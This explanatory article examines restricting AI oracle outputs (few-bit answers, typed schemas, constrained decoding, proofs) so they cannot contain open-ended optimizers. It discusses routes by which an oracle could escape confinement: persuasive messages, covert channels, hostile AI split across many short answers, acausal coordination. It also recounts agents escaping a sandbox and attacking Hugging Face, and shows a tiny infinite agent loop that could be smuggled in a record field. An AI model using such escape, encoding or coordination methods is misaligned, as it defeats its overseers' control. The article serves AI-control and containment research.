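# Restricting AI outputs so that they cannot contain open-ended optimizers

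## What an output restriction is supposed to prevent

An output restriction limits the form of an AI system's output. For example, it might allow only a few bits instead of free text, or require a program to come with a proof that it works correctly. Most proposals concern an *oracle*, an AI system whose only permitted action is to answer questions. An oracle's answers can have effects long after it produces them, so it is not necessarily safe just because it cannot operate machinery or spend money. AI safety researchers worry in particular about answers that contain or start a process that pursues some target without limit.

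Suppose a logistics firm asks an oracle for software to run a warehouse by assigning robots to shelves, reordering stock and booking lorries. The code in the reply could contain an open-ended optimizer. For example, it might include a planner that considers every action available to it in order to keep the shelves full. Once the firm has connected the program to email, a bank account and a cloud provider, those actions include much more than moving boxes.

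The firm might refuse code and ask instead for a written operating plan, which staff would carry out in place of a processor. If the plan requires managers to measure throughput each week, keep whichever change raised it, shift budget towards the sites where it worked, and repeat, then it is still a search procedure, even though each page may look ordinary on its own.

Or the reply might not mention shelves, and instead argue persuasively that the job needs a more capable system with open network access and explain how to build or release one. The dangerous process would then start only once the reader acted on the reply, so nobody inspecting the message would find it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* lists weaknesses of this sort: people remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering, and may come to depend on the oracle. The paper still rates oracles as strictly safer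 than general AIs.

The *receiver* of an output is whoever or whatever reads or runs it. An interpreter receives the warehouse code, the staff receive the plan, and a manager receives the message. Much of the danger depends on what the receiver does with the output, since a planner that is printed out and never run does nothing.

### What counts as an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. A routine that compares ten thousand picking routes and keeps the shortest is an optimizer. The paper uses a bottle cap as an example of something that is not an optimizer, because the cap keeps water in the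 bottle very well without running a search; its designer did the searching. Similarly, a rule such as "reorder when fewer than twenty boxes remain" contains no optimizer, even though it may keep a shelf as well stocked as any planner would.

Most optimizers in this sense are harmless. The routine for picking routes, for example, stops once it has compared its routes. An *open-ended optimizer* is a process that, once running, keeps choosing actions that push the world towards a target, with no fixed limit on time, resources or subject. An example is software that keeps looking for anything that would lower delivery costs, from a new supplier to a change in the law. An *embedded optimizer* is a search or planning process inside a program, plan or message that someone requested for another purpose, such as a search over bidding strategies inside a module meant to format invoices. An embedded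 optimizer can be small and bounded, and an open-ended one need not be embedded, since a reckless buyer can order one on purpose. Output restrictions are aimed mainly at optimizers that are both open-ended and embedded.

An output can contain an optimizer that nobody intended. Hubinger and colleagues call this "unintended optimization" and list it as one of their two main safety concerns. Training may produce a neural network that runs a powerful optimization procedure, even though its programmers never meant it to, because the procedure helps with the task. They write about learned networks, but the reasoning seems to carry over to requested code. If including a planner makes a warehouse program score better, a strong enough search for good warehouse programs will sometimes find one that includes a planner. Their underlying worry is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and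 they say it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for that, which matters for any attempt to ban search outright.

Their definition classifies a system by its internal structure and expressly not by its input-output behaviour. In computability theory, an *extensional property* depends only on what a program computes, so all programs that compute the same function either have it or lack it. An *intensional property* depends on how the program computes it. *Extensional collapse situations I* (Bucciarelli, 2011) gives an example of each: giving no result on input 0 is extensional, while taking more or fewer than 100 steps on input 0 is intensional. Two warehouse programs could return the same picking route for every possible list of orders, one by looking it up in an enormous table and the other by searching. Only the program that searches contains an optimizer, but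 comparing inputs with outputs would not distinguish the two.

However, as Bucciarelli points out, which differences between programs count as extensional depends on which behaviours one's model of computation records. In one of his examples, one function returns "true" without looking at its argument, and another inspects its argument and then returns "true" either way. These are the same function if the computation of every argument finishes, but if one might never finish, the second function hangs where the first returns "true", and the difference becomes extensional. So anyone who counts running time, memory use or network calls as part of a program's behaviour can control some things that a list of inputs and outputs would miss.

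### Two aims that are easy to confuse

An output restriction can be designed to keep optimization out of the output, or to allow it and limit what it can affect. In the warehouse, the firm could reject any program that contains a planner, or accept the planner and let the program output only a robot's number and a shelf's number.

Achieving one of these aims does not achieve the other. A paragraph of text runs no search, so it contains no optimizer in the sense defined above, but an AI system may have selected every word of it for its effect on the reader. The persuasive message to the manager, for example, is like the bottle cap in being the product of a search that took place elsewhere. Conversely, a powerful planner may be tolerable if its moves affect only a simulated warehouse and nobody acts on the results.

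In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) focus largely on limiting an AI's effects. They argue that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world, so they would place checks at the point of action. For example, a DNA synthesis machine would not operate without a proof of safety. A sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted software, has the same aim and blocks forbidden steps as they occur. Kang and Kim (2026) stress in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* that sandboxing is not meant to show that the program inside is safe. A sandbox contains the program only if every path out passes through the monitor.

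That condition failed in July 2026. OpenAI was running agents on hacking tasks in an isolated environment that it had already tested and validated. The agents escaped through the server that supplied their software packages, the only part of the environment with some connection to the internet, and roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kang and Kim describe the episode and conclude that a sandbox replaces a claim about the program with a claim about the monitor, which needs its own support. They allow that this can still be worthwhile when the paths out are few enough to list, because someone can then check them all, and the remaining risk is that the list does not match the system actually in use. This is a reason to prefer narrow outputs to wide ones, regardless of what they contain.

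### Rice's theorem and the room it leaves

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, applies to any extensional property, meaning one that depends only on a program's input-output behavior, that some programs have and others lack. It states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property. If danger is defined as such a property, then no detector can read any program and always report correctly whether it is dangerous, so an output restriction can't rely on a perfect detector to keep optimizers out.

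Brossard (2026), in *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem*, gives a short version of the argument. For any polynomial equation, we can write two programs that search for a solution by trying whole numbers one after another. If there is a solution, program A finds it and then behaves like some program known to have the property, while program B finds it and then behaves like some program known to lack it, so a correct detector gives them different verdicts. If there is no solution, both programs search forever. They then compute the same (empty) function, so the detector has to give them the same verdict. Comparing the two verdicts would therefore reveal whether the equation has a solution, and a result completed in 1970 shows that no algorithm can do this for every equation. Brossard checked the argument in Rocq, a proof assistant.

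Several papers have drawn pessimistic conclusions about AI from this kind of result. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies it to whether an AI system would harm people and whether anyone could contain it. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies it to whether an arbitrary model always satisfies a given test of its answers. The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't fully support the first paper's title. Undecidability means that no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, but as Kang and Kim note, it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. The logistics firm doesn't need a verdict on every program, because it can refuse by default and accept only programs from a class it knows how to check.

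Checking of this sort needs a specification and a proof checker. A *specification* is a formal statement of which outputs or behaviours a program may produce for each input, for example "for every list of orders, return a list of shelf numbers between 1 and 400". A *proof checker* is a small program that accepts or rejects a formal proof, so that no one has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Its core is called the *kernel*. Tegmark and Omohundro report that the checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, is about 300 lines of Python. They would let an AI write the code and the proof but never the checker.

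Programmers have used the same arrangement for years for reasons unrelated to AI. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) describes proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a certificate that its user can check independently, so the user need not trust the producer. If the property is only type safety (roughly, that the program never treats one kind of data as another), the check reduces to the type-checking that Java systems perform on compiled code. The drawback is that the user rejects some good programs because their programmers wrote them in the wrong form or could not find a proof. Kang and Kim add that some safe programs have no proof in a given formal theory.

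Melo and colleagues describe a still simpler approach, which is to judge each answer instead of the program. A test examines the input together with the model's output, and if the output fails, the user receives a harmless default instead. Provided that the model always finishes, every answer that gets through has passed the test, whatever produced it. They concede that the hard part is writing the test. A test for shelf numbers takes one line of code, but nobody knows how to write one for a memo that might persuade a manager to do something.

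Rice's theorem does not cover intensional properties, such as whether a program contains a planner. But Kang and Kim prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will ever break a rule while running, such as a rule against leaving its sandbox. Their proof considers programs that first carry out an unrelated computation and break the rule only if it finishes. Much the same argument should rule out a perfect detector of programs that start a planner, so long as the unrelated computation does not itself count as planning. None of these theorems strictly applies to a real computer, because its memory is finite and someone could in principle list all its states. But a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states, and for billions of bits no one will ever finish the list.

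### Where the idea came from

The computer scientist Butler Lampson posed the original problem, which did not involve AI, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer runs someone else's program, the service, on private data. The service can harm the customer by failing to perform as advertised or by leaking the data to the service's owner. Lampson set bad performance aside because it had no general technical solution "short of program certification" and at least left the customer with wrong results to show the vendor. Leaks leave no such evidence, and he called preventing them the confinement problem.

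One of the leaks Lampson described uses the bill. The service's owner has to see a copy, so the service can encode stolen data in the amounts. Lampson wrote that restricting the form of bills cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, though eliminating it takes more far-reaching measures. Other leaks bypass the official outputs. For example, a service can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program can read the message from the machine's performance. Lampson called this a covert channel; the broader term *side channel* covers any route, including timing, by which information leaves a system outside the specified output. He doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every such channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He also insisted that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program when it runs, not an intrinsic property of the program,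 so his whole project falls under the aim of limiting effects.

Roman Yampolskiy applied the problem to AI in *Leakproofing the Singularity Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem* (2012), which set out to formalize a suggestion by the philosopher David Chalmers. Yampolskiy's AI confinement problem is to keep an artificial intelligence in an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, without authorization from whoever is in charge of the confinement. The aim is to protect the outside world from what comes out, whereas Lampson wanted to protect the customer's secrets.

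A correct bill hurts nobody, but the warehouse software is also an authorized output, and it may be the most dangerous thing that leaves the box. Lampson's reason for setting bad performance aside fails here, because the firm may discover what it has installed only after the damage is done. Output restrictions narrow the authorized channel itself, which addresses the half of the problem he left alone. The low-bandwidth oracle gives answers of a few bits, the provability oracle outputs only a checked proof, and the formal confinement prototype releases code only with a proof that the code meets a specification.

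It is easy to make a restriction safe by making it useless, and just as easy to move the danger somewhere the restriction does not reach. Three questions help to catch both:

1. What does the restriction exclude? A ban on code would stop the warehouse planner, and would let through the operating plan and the persuasive message.
2. What useful work survives it? A one-bit answer can tell the firm whether to open a second loading bay, but it will not run the robots.
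3. What does it assume about the receiver? A list of shelf numbers is harmless to an interpreter that only looks up shelves. It may be something else to a person who has agreed to treat the numbers as a code, or to another AI system that goes looking for a pattern in them.

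## Answers limited to a few bits

The crudest way to restrict an output is to make it short. If the logistics firm lets its oracle reply only "yes" or "no", the reply is too short to contain a planner, an operating plan or a persuasive message. A *low-bandwidth channel* is an output channel that carries only a few bits per question, where one bit is the information in a choice between two options. Choosing one item from a list of n takes log₂ n bits, so choosing among 1,024 items takes 10 bits, and picking one of the warehouse's 400 shelves takes a little under 9.

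### The low-bandwidth oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) turned this idea into a definite design, starting from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and it gets the largest possible reward for escaping and less for anything else. At least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead to its release, perhaps by tricking or bribing whoever reads it. The one favourable assumption is that the box is perfect, so the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. An oracle free to output anything would then choose the output that releases it.

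The low-bandwidth oracle picks one answer from a list L, which its users write before asking anything. They leave out any answer that might lead to an escape. If they want to allow general messages, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. The users read the oracle's answer, act on it, wait to see what happens, and then give the oracle a reward that depends on its answer and what followed. One complete round of question, answer and reward is called an *episode*.

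In one of their examples, L is a list of companies on a stock exchange, and the users want to know which company's shares will do best over the next week. At the end of the week they rank the companies and give the oracle a reward of (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies and r is the rank of the one it chose. With five companies, the best choice gets 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0. The users don't have to state the question, because a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out from the list what they want to know. Armstrong and O'Rourke think this would let people ask questions even when they can recognise a good answer only once they see it.

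The reward has to be episodic, so that the oracle maximizes only the reward for its next output. An oracle that also maximized reward from later rounds might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but together lead to its escape.

The safety claim is that the oracle still has an incentive to escape, but no answer on the list L would free it, so the best it can do is answer well. This follows from the premises, and depends mainly on the premise that L contains nothing dangerous. For the yes-or-no version, Armstrong and O'Rourke judge it highly unlikely that either word would free the oracle. They give no method for finding how long a message must be to become dangerous. The only harm in their model is the oracle's own release. If an answer led someone to start an open-ended optimizer elsewhere while the oracle stayed in its box, the model would treat it as an ordinary answer.

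The answer can also change the outcome the oracle is supposed to predict, because people read it. If the oracle names a company whose share price will rise, investors may buy the shares and push the price up, which makes the answer correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend *top answer preserving* questions, for which the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. The logistics firm should not ask which supplier will deliver the most next quarter if it plans to send its orders to whichever one the oracle picks.

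The same paper proposes a *counterfactual oracle*. In rare episodes, the system erases the oracle's answer before anyone reads it, and an automatic process later scores the answer against what happened. The oracle earns a reward only in these episodes, so it has no incentive to manipulate readers. Its answers can be long, but they describe what would happen if nobody read them.

### What people would ask it

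In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions to ask either kind of oracle. In his own example, a funder is choosing among a million AI safety projects. The low-bandwidth oracle names one team, the funder picks another at random, and both receive funding for a year. The oracle earns its reward if the funder then judges that the oracle's team did better. Naming one project in a million takes about 20 bits, and the randomly chosen team serves as a baseline for measuring success.

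The table lists five of the entries for the low-bandwidth oracle. The entrants did not say how long their lists would be, so the sizes are based on plausible lengths.

| What the oracle is to find | Permitted answers | Size of one answer | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best criticism of a plan for building a safe AI | Lines of thought that people have listed | 5 bits for 32 lines | Judges find it more useful than a random one |
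| The most serious bug in some software | A place in the code and a type of bug | 22 bits for a million places and four types | Experts look there and find a serious bug |
| The most overlooked comment on a forum | All existing comments | 20 bits for a million comments | Judges score it well above its actual rating |
| Evidence of the most serious crime under way or planned | A point on Earth and a kind of place to search | 46 bits for 10-metre squares and 16 kinds of place | Investigators uncover a serious crime |
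| The best course of action | Actions that people have listed | 3 bits for eight actions | Judges like the consequences |

Armstrong announced in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) that the entries on criticising plans and detecting crime shared the low-bandwidth prize. Nobody ran any of these schemes, and one person judged them, so they show what inventive people could think of rather than what works. In each scheme, people supply the candidates, or at least a grid of possible answers, and the oracle points to one. This can be very useful when there are many candidates and each is easy to check, as with bugs. The oracle would not write new warehouse software for the logistics firm, but it could help the firm choose among programs that other people had written.

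Some entrants also counted fairly long answers as "low" bandwidth. An answer of 46 bits picks out one possibility in about 70 trillion. Another entry would have the oracle guess the forgotten passwords of bitcoin wallets, which software would paste in without anyone reading them. Armstrong pointed out that there are far too many possible passwords to meet the technical definition of low bandwidth, but he accepted the entry as somewhat in the spirit. It limits how much information reaches a human reader but still lets a lot reach the software.

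### A bound on harmful answers

People can read every item on a list of twenty answers, but not a million programs. A counting argument can partly replace reading them all, and it works even if some of the candidate answers are harmful, as long as those are rare.

The argument needs a *reference distribution*, which is a way of drawing answers at random without the oracle's influence. For the warehouse, this might mean drawing from the loading plans that competent human planners would write. Let P(a) be the probability of drawing answer a in this way, and let H be the set of harmful answers, with total probability q. The oracle may now influence the choice, but it may not make any answer more than 2ᵏ times as likely as it was before. If D(a) is the new probability of answer a, then D(a) ≤ 2ᵏP(a) for every a. Adding this up over all the answers in H gives

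D(H) ≤ 2ᵏP(H) = 2ᵏq.

Suppose one answer in a trillion is harmful, so q = 10⁻¹². Since 2²⁰ is about a million, an oracle with 20 bits of influence produces a harmful answer with probability at most about one in a million. With 30 bits, the bound is about one in a thousand. With 40 bits, it is about 1.1, which excludes nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

To enforce the rule, a machine that the oracle doesn't control can draw 2ᵏ candidates from the reference distribution and let the oracle pick one. If the machine draws 1,024 loading plans, the oracle has 10 bits of influence. The oracle can choose a harmful plan only if the machine drew one, which has a probability of at most 1,024q.

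The bound does not help when the oracle chooses from a fixed list. If one item on a list of 1,024 is harmful and the reference distribution gives every item an equal chance, then q is 1/1,024 and the bound is exactly 1, and the oracle can choose the harmful item every time.

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* obeys the same inequality. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents it as a safer alternative to a system that maximizes its objective. Taylor's example of the problem is a system that maximizes its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a reference distribution by how well they serve the objective and picks at random from some top fraction of them. If it uses the top 1/1,024, no action becomes more than 1,024 times as likely as it was in the reference distribution, so the quantilizer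 has 10 bits of influence in the sense used here.

The bound can't be used without knowing q, and sampling is an impractical way to estimate it when harmful answers are this rare. The firm would have to draw about three trillion answers and find none harmful to be 95% confident that fewer than one in a trillion is harmful. It would also have to be able to recognise a harmful answer. In practice, q would come from somebody's judgement about what ordinary planners write.

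The inequality also limits how useful the oracle can be. If good answers have reference probability u, the oracle can deliver one with probability at most 2ᵏu. When one plan in a million is good and one in a trillion is harmful, 20 bits may be enough to find a good plan while keeping the risk near one in a million. But if good plans are as rare as harmful ones, any number of bits large enough to find a good plan also voids the guarantee. The method therefore suits problems where people occasionally find an excellent answer by luck but almost never find a catastrophic one. If the reference were random strings of bytes, both harmful and useful programs would be vanishingly rare.

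One contest entry proposed that the oracle prove such a bound about itself. The users first define mathematically which strings count as valid answers, though they may not be able to find any. They also choose a reference distribution over all strings, such as one that makes longer strings steadily less likely and strings of equal length equally likely. They then restrict this distribution to the valid strings. The oracle supplies a program that produces answers at random and a proof that no answer is more than c times as likely under the program as under the restricted distribution. If a trusted proof checker accepts the proof, the users run the program and read one answer.

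When c is 1, the two distributions must be identical, because each adds up to 1 and neither can exceed the other anywhere. The oracle then controls only whether the users get an answer, which is one bit. But it has to know the valid answers well enough to sample from them faithfully, which may be much harder than finding one. Each doubling of c makes the task easier and gives the oracle another bit of influence. The users must supply the random numbers the program uses, because an oracle that chose them could steer the program to any answer the program can produce.

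The proof would limit how far the oracle can tilt the choice among valid answers, but not how many of those answers are harmful. The entrant gave the example of programs that predict a sequence well. Careful human effort might produce a safe one, while a random draw from all such programs might not. The same accounting will matter later, when many programs meet one specification and the choice among them is free. The entrant also warned against raising c after every failure, because an oracle that can cooperate with itself across episodes could stay silent until the users had raised c far enough for its purposes.

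### Many short answers

Limiting the size of each answer does not limit the total information an oracle can send. If it gives m answers, each chosen from n options, there are nᵐ possible sequences, so the sequence can carry m log₂ n bits. If the warehouse asks for 1,000 shelf assignments an hour, each from 400 shelves, the oracle can send more than a kilobyte every hour and about 26 kilobytes a day, enough for a substantial program. Lampson's restricted bills have the same weakness, since a service that leaks a few bits in each bill can leak more in the next month's bill.

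How repetition affects the 2ᵏ bound depends on how the harm arises. If a single answer can be harmful, the risks at worst add up. With q = 10⁻¹² and 20 bits of influence per answer, a thousand answers carry a total risk of at most about one in a thousand. If the harm instead comes from a combination of answers, the bound has to compare the oracle's whole sequence with a randomly drawn one, and the factors multiply to 2ᵐᵏ for m answers. If one random sequence in a trillion is harmful, ten answers with only 4 bits each are enough to push the bound above 1, where it no longer limits the risk.

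Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which users trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. The users might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits of the answer and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can contribute half of a dangerous 10-bit message that frees both oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore prefer questions that split into parts users can verify one at a time.

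That rules out many of the uses businesses care about. The warehouse needs its next shelf number within seconds, but it may take weeks to learn whether the last thousand assignments were good.

### Whether separate runs could coordinate

A long series of answers would be less worrying if the oracle had what *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls episodic myopia, meaning that it chooses each prediction only for that prediction's outcome and ignores the effect on other predictions. A commenter on Armstrong's post *Oracle paper* asked whether this just assumes that the AI will behave well. Armstrong replied that designers give the oracle its goal, so in theory they can make the goal episodic and train the oracle accordingly.

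Participants in the contest doubted that training would deliver this. One pointed out that gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, does not distinguish a model whose goals concern one episode from a model whose goals span many, since both can earn the same rewards during training. Paul Christiano objected to inferring that a model won't manipulate anyone from the fact that manipulation earns no reward. He wanted an argument that training will find a model with the desired property. His standard seems right for trained systems, because the reward determines which behaviour the trainers select but not what goals the resulting model has. A model with goals that extend across episodes can spread a message over many answers whenever it can tell where it is in the series.

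Myopic runs might still cooperate if they can see each other's answers. Suppose several answers together would create a hostile AI that could reward each run before that run's episode ended. The first run then has a reason to supply its piece, because later runs will see it and add theirs. Settling each reward before asking the next question removes that reason. So does having all the runs answer at once without seeing each other's answers, provided each run treats the others' answers as fixed.

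Some decision theorists think that agents needn't treat each other's choices as fixed. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* defines acausal trade as two agents each working out what the other would like and doing it, so that both benefit even if they can't communicate. In *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong sketches a case where low-bandwidth oracles each output a fragment of a hostile AI, which takes over and gives them all the maximum reward. Copies of one model would be good candidates for this, since each has reason to expect the others to reason as it does. A comment on *Oracle paper* describes a related possibility, in which an oracle's own dangerous answer gives it evidence that earlier oracles in its position did the same, and so that one of them may already be free and about to release it.

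Another commenter, writing under Armstrong's post on acausal trade, described a case with no deliberate cooperation. One oracle predicts share prices and another predicts crop yields, each as they would be without its own answer. Both sets of numbers happen to encode the same hostile AI, which, once someone runs it, manipulates markets and harvests to match the numbers. Each prediction is then correct given the other, and the commenter argued that making the oracles myopic would not help. The example shows that such a pair of predictions could be consistent, but not that the oracles would arrive at it, since an ordinary pair of forecasts is also consistent.

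Coordination also faces practical obstacles. To send a 1,000-bit message in pieces of 10 bits, a hundred runs have to settle on the same message and the same code, and each has to know which piece to send. Something on the receiving side then has to assemble the pieces. Every run that sends its piece instead of its best answer loses reward in its own episode, and gains nothing in return if too many of the others answer honestly. Armstrong himself says that whether oracles of this kind would try to produce a hostile AI depends on their decision theories, their incentives and the setup, including the users' precautions.

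For mathematical questions, one contest entrant suggested running a random number of oracles with different starting conditions and showing people an answer only if all of them agree. Another participant replied that lying oracles might also agree if there is a single most profitable lie.

The arguments for coordination concern idealised reasoners that trained models may not resemble, and the arguments against it rely on obstacles that a sufficiently capable system might overcome. It therefore seems prudent for users to treat a series of m answers, each chosen from n options, as one message of m log₂ n bits, unless they can close each episode before the next begins.

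### How few bits an optimizer needs

Whether a budget of 20 bits or 2,000 is safe depends partly on how many bits it takes to specify an optimizer. The standard measure of description length is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that makes a given machine produce a given output. Changing the machine changes the answer, but only up to a point. According to the *invariance theorem*, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s, any two universal machines U and V satisfy

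K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every output x,

where K_U and K_V are the complexities on the two machines and c does not depend on x. To see why, take the shortest program that produces x on machine V, and put in front of it an interpreter that lets machine U run programs written for V. The combined program produces x on machine U, and c is the length of the interpreter.

The theorem's constant c, the length of the interpreter, hardly matters for very long outputs, since one megabyte is negligible if x takes a terabyte to describe. But for a message of a few hundred bits, c can be far larger than the message. The receiver may already hold gigabytes of software that the message only has to name, so however short the limit, a message within it could describe an optimizer to some receiver.

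The description can be short even for a bare computer. *Levin search*, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, solves any problem whose solutions a computer can check. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives a program of length l bits about 2⁻ˡ of the running time, and checks their outputs. If some program of length l finds a solution in t steps, Levin search finds one in roughly 2ˡt steps, plus the time spent on checking. It takes only a few lines of code, and if the target were "find something better than the last result", it might never stop. But it would make almost no progress, because the factor 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹ if the shortest good program is 1,000 bits long.

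A computer with a capable AI agent installed is a very different receiver. In July 2025, a date given in Future AGI's *Ralph loop*, the software engineer Geoffrey Huntley published a technique that he named Ralph, after a character in *The Simpsons*. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What is loop engineering* quotes his description of its purest form, which is a single line for the Bash command shell:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

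The line is 46 bytes long, or 368 bits. The colon is a command that always succeeds, so the loop never ends on its own. On each pass, the computer feeds the instructions in PROMPT.md to a coding agent, which plans and carries out some work. Huntley says the technique has defects but estimates that it could replace most outsourcing at most companies for projects that start from scratch.

The 46-byte line works only if someone has already written the instructions. A message could include its own by replacing "cat PROMPT.md" with "echo Keep cutting delivery costs", which brings the line to 65 bytes, or 520 bits. The agent does all the planning, while the message only supplies a target and removes the stopping point. If the agent can use the network and spend the firm's money, the result comes close to the open-ended optimizer the firm hoped to exclude.

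The message must be longer if the machine can reach an AI model over the network but has no agent installed. A minimal agent sends the task to the model, runs the command it returns, adds the result to the conversation, and repeats. A programmer can write this in a few dozen lines, or one to two kilobytes. The warehouse's stream of shelf numbers carries that much in an hour or two, but the numbers are harmless as long as the warehouse software only uses them to look up shelves.

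At the other extreme, one bit is enough if the firm has already built the program and asks the oracle whether to run it. Armstrong and O'Rourke judge that neither "yes" nor "no" would release an oracle, but that depends on what the users have decided to do when they hear the answer. A comment on the contest makes a similar point about the entry in which the oracle picks the best course of action from a list. If a hostile AI were about to appear and one of the listed actions would stop it, the oracle would recommend a different action, under which the hostile AI wins and gives the oracle the maximum reward. This might happen even if every action on the list looked sensible and the answer was only three bits long.

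Users have to ask what the receiver would do after each permitted answer, because the number of bits doesn't determine this. A one-bit verdict that a proof has passed a checker leaves the oracle less room to mislead, but it can still start a dangerous program if someone has connected it to the program's switch.

### Limits on data that protect model weights

AI companies also limit how much data leaves their computers, but they do it to stop thieves from copying a model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Redwood Research points out in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that weights, unlike emails or source code, are very large files. At the extreme, a company might cap uploads so tightly that an attacker in full control of its servers could not get the weights out, while customers still received their answers.

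Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* (May 2025) describes a preliminary version of this among more than 100 security controls. The company's *egress bandwidth controls* restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold model weights. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone is copying the weights. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough that a thief would struggle to copy the weights out before being noticed, even after compromising much of the rest of the system.

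A cap on outgoing data has to leave room for the text that customers pay for. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, give the example of a cable limited to 100 gigabytes a day, which would take ten days to copy out a one-terabyte model. But their rough estimate is that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is also about a terabyte. A cap high enough to serve all those customers would therefore let the whole model out in about a day. Compressing the text before it leaves would allow a lower cap. A reader who replied to the paper put both the daily text and the model size at between 1 and 10 terabytes, counting the text for each data centre separately.

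These limits work because a thief who starts with bare hardware needs nearly the whole file. But the same 100-gigabyte cap would allow about two billion copies of Huntley's 46-byte line a day, and a receiver that already has an agent installed needs only one.

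## Answers limited to typed data

A length cap treats all messages of the same size alike. The logistics firm could instead accept only certain kinds of answer, such as a shelf number between 1 and 400, a date, a supplier from a list, or a record that combines several of these. Such values are *typed data*, and a *schema* describes the records the firm will accept. Most business software already exchanges data this way, so the restriction is easy to adopt. A record made of numbers also seems to leave little room for a program, though how much room depends on the record's fields and on what reads them.

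### How a model is held to a format

A language model writes one *token* at a time, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running it draws one. In *constrained decoding*, before each draw, the software sets to zero the probability of every token that would break the required format. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their total, Z, so that they add up to 1.

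*Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) shows how to do this with little computation. In its toy example, the vocabulary has five strings ("A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1") and the output must be a decimal number. At the start, the software masks "A" and allows the rest. If the model generates ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" remain. The software needs to store only its current stage in the format, and it can list in advance the tokens that each stage allows. Looking up that list is much faster than checking tens of thousands of tokens at every step. The paper extends the method to nested formats such as JSON, a common notation for records, where the software must also track open brackets.

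The method has also been extended to Python, so a mask can guarantee a well-formed program as readily as a well-formed number, and any safety comes from the choice of format.

The guarantee also depends on the masking software. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six masking systems on schemas from a collection of about 10,000, and the best supported twice as many as the worst. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that masks raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, leaving about one in thirteen invalid. To avoid relying on the mask, the firm can have a short program at the receiving end check each finished record and discard any that don't fit the schema. This check matters more for safety than the mask does, because it works even if the AI has tampered with the mask.

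### What a record can carry

Suppose the oracle may add entries to the firm's calendar, each with a day of the month and an hour. There are 31 × 24 = 744 possible entries, so each carries log₂ 744, or about 9.5 bits. If the firm also lets the oracle give each entry a 200-character title, using 95 printable characters, the title carries 200 × log₂ 95, or about 1,300 bits. That is nearly 140 times as much as the day and hour together, and enough for three copies of the 46-byte agent loop described earlier.

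Other types can also hold more than they appear to. A file's bytes can be read as one very large whole number, so a field that accepts any integer can hold any file. A list with no maximum length can too. Even a tightly limited record can carry extra information in its layout, because the same number can appear as 7, 7.0 or 7.00 and the fields can come in any order. The receiving program can remove this extra information by reading the values and rewriting them in one standard form.

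### What the format costs

A model that has to answer immediately cannot work through intermediate steps. A language model produces each token with a computation of fixed depth, however hard the question is, so a format that allows only "yes" or "no" limits it to one such computation. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that under any format with finitely many possible answers, a model can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that constant-depth circuits can handle. Most theorists believe that this class excludes some ordinary problems, such as deciding whether a network of one-way streets contains a route from one place to another. If the format allows intermediate steps, some models of the same kind can imitate any computer program, using roughly one token per step.

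CRANE therefore lets the model reason freely until it writes an opening marker, and applies the mask only from there to the closing marker. The researchers tested it on school maths problems with letters in place of the numbers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, solved 29% with the mask alone, 29% with free reasoning alone, and 38% with CRANE. Free reasoning alone did no better partly because 18% of the formulas it produced were malformed. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) had a model with one billion parameters write a free draft before the constrained answer, which raised its score on a similar test from 15.2% to 39.0%.

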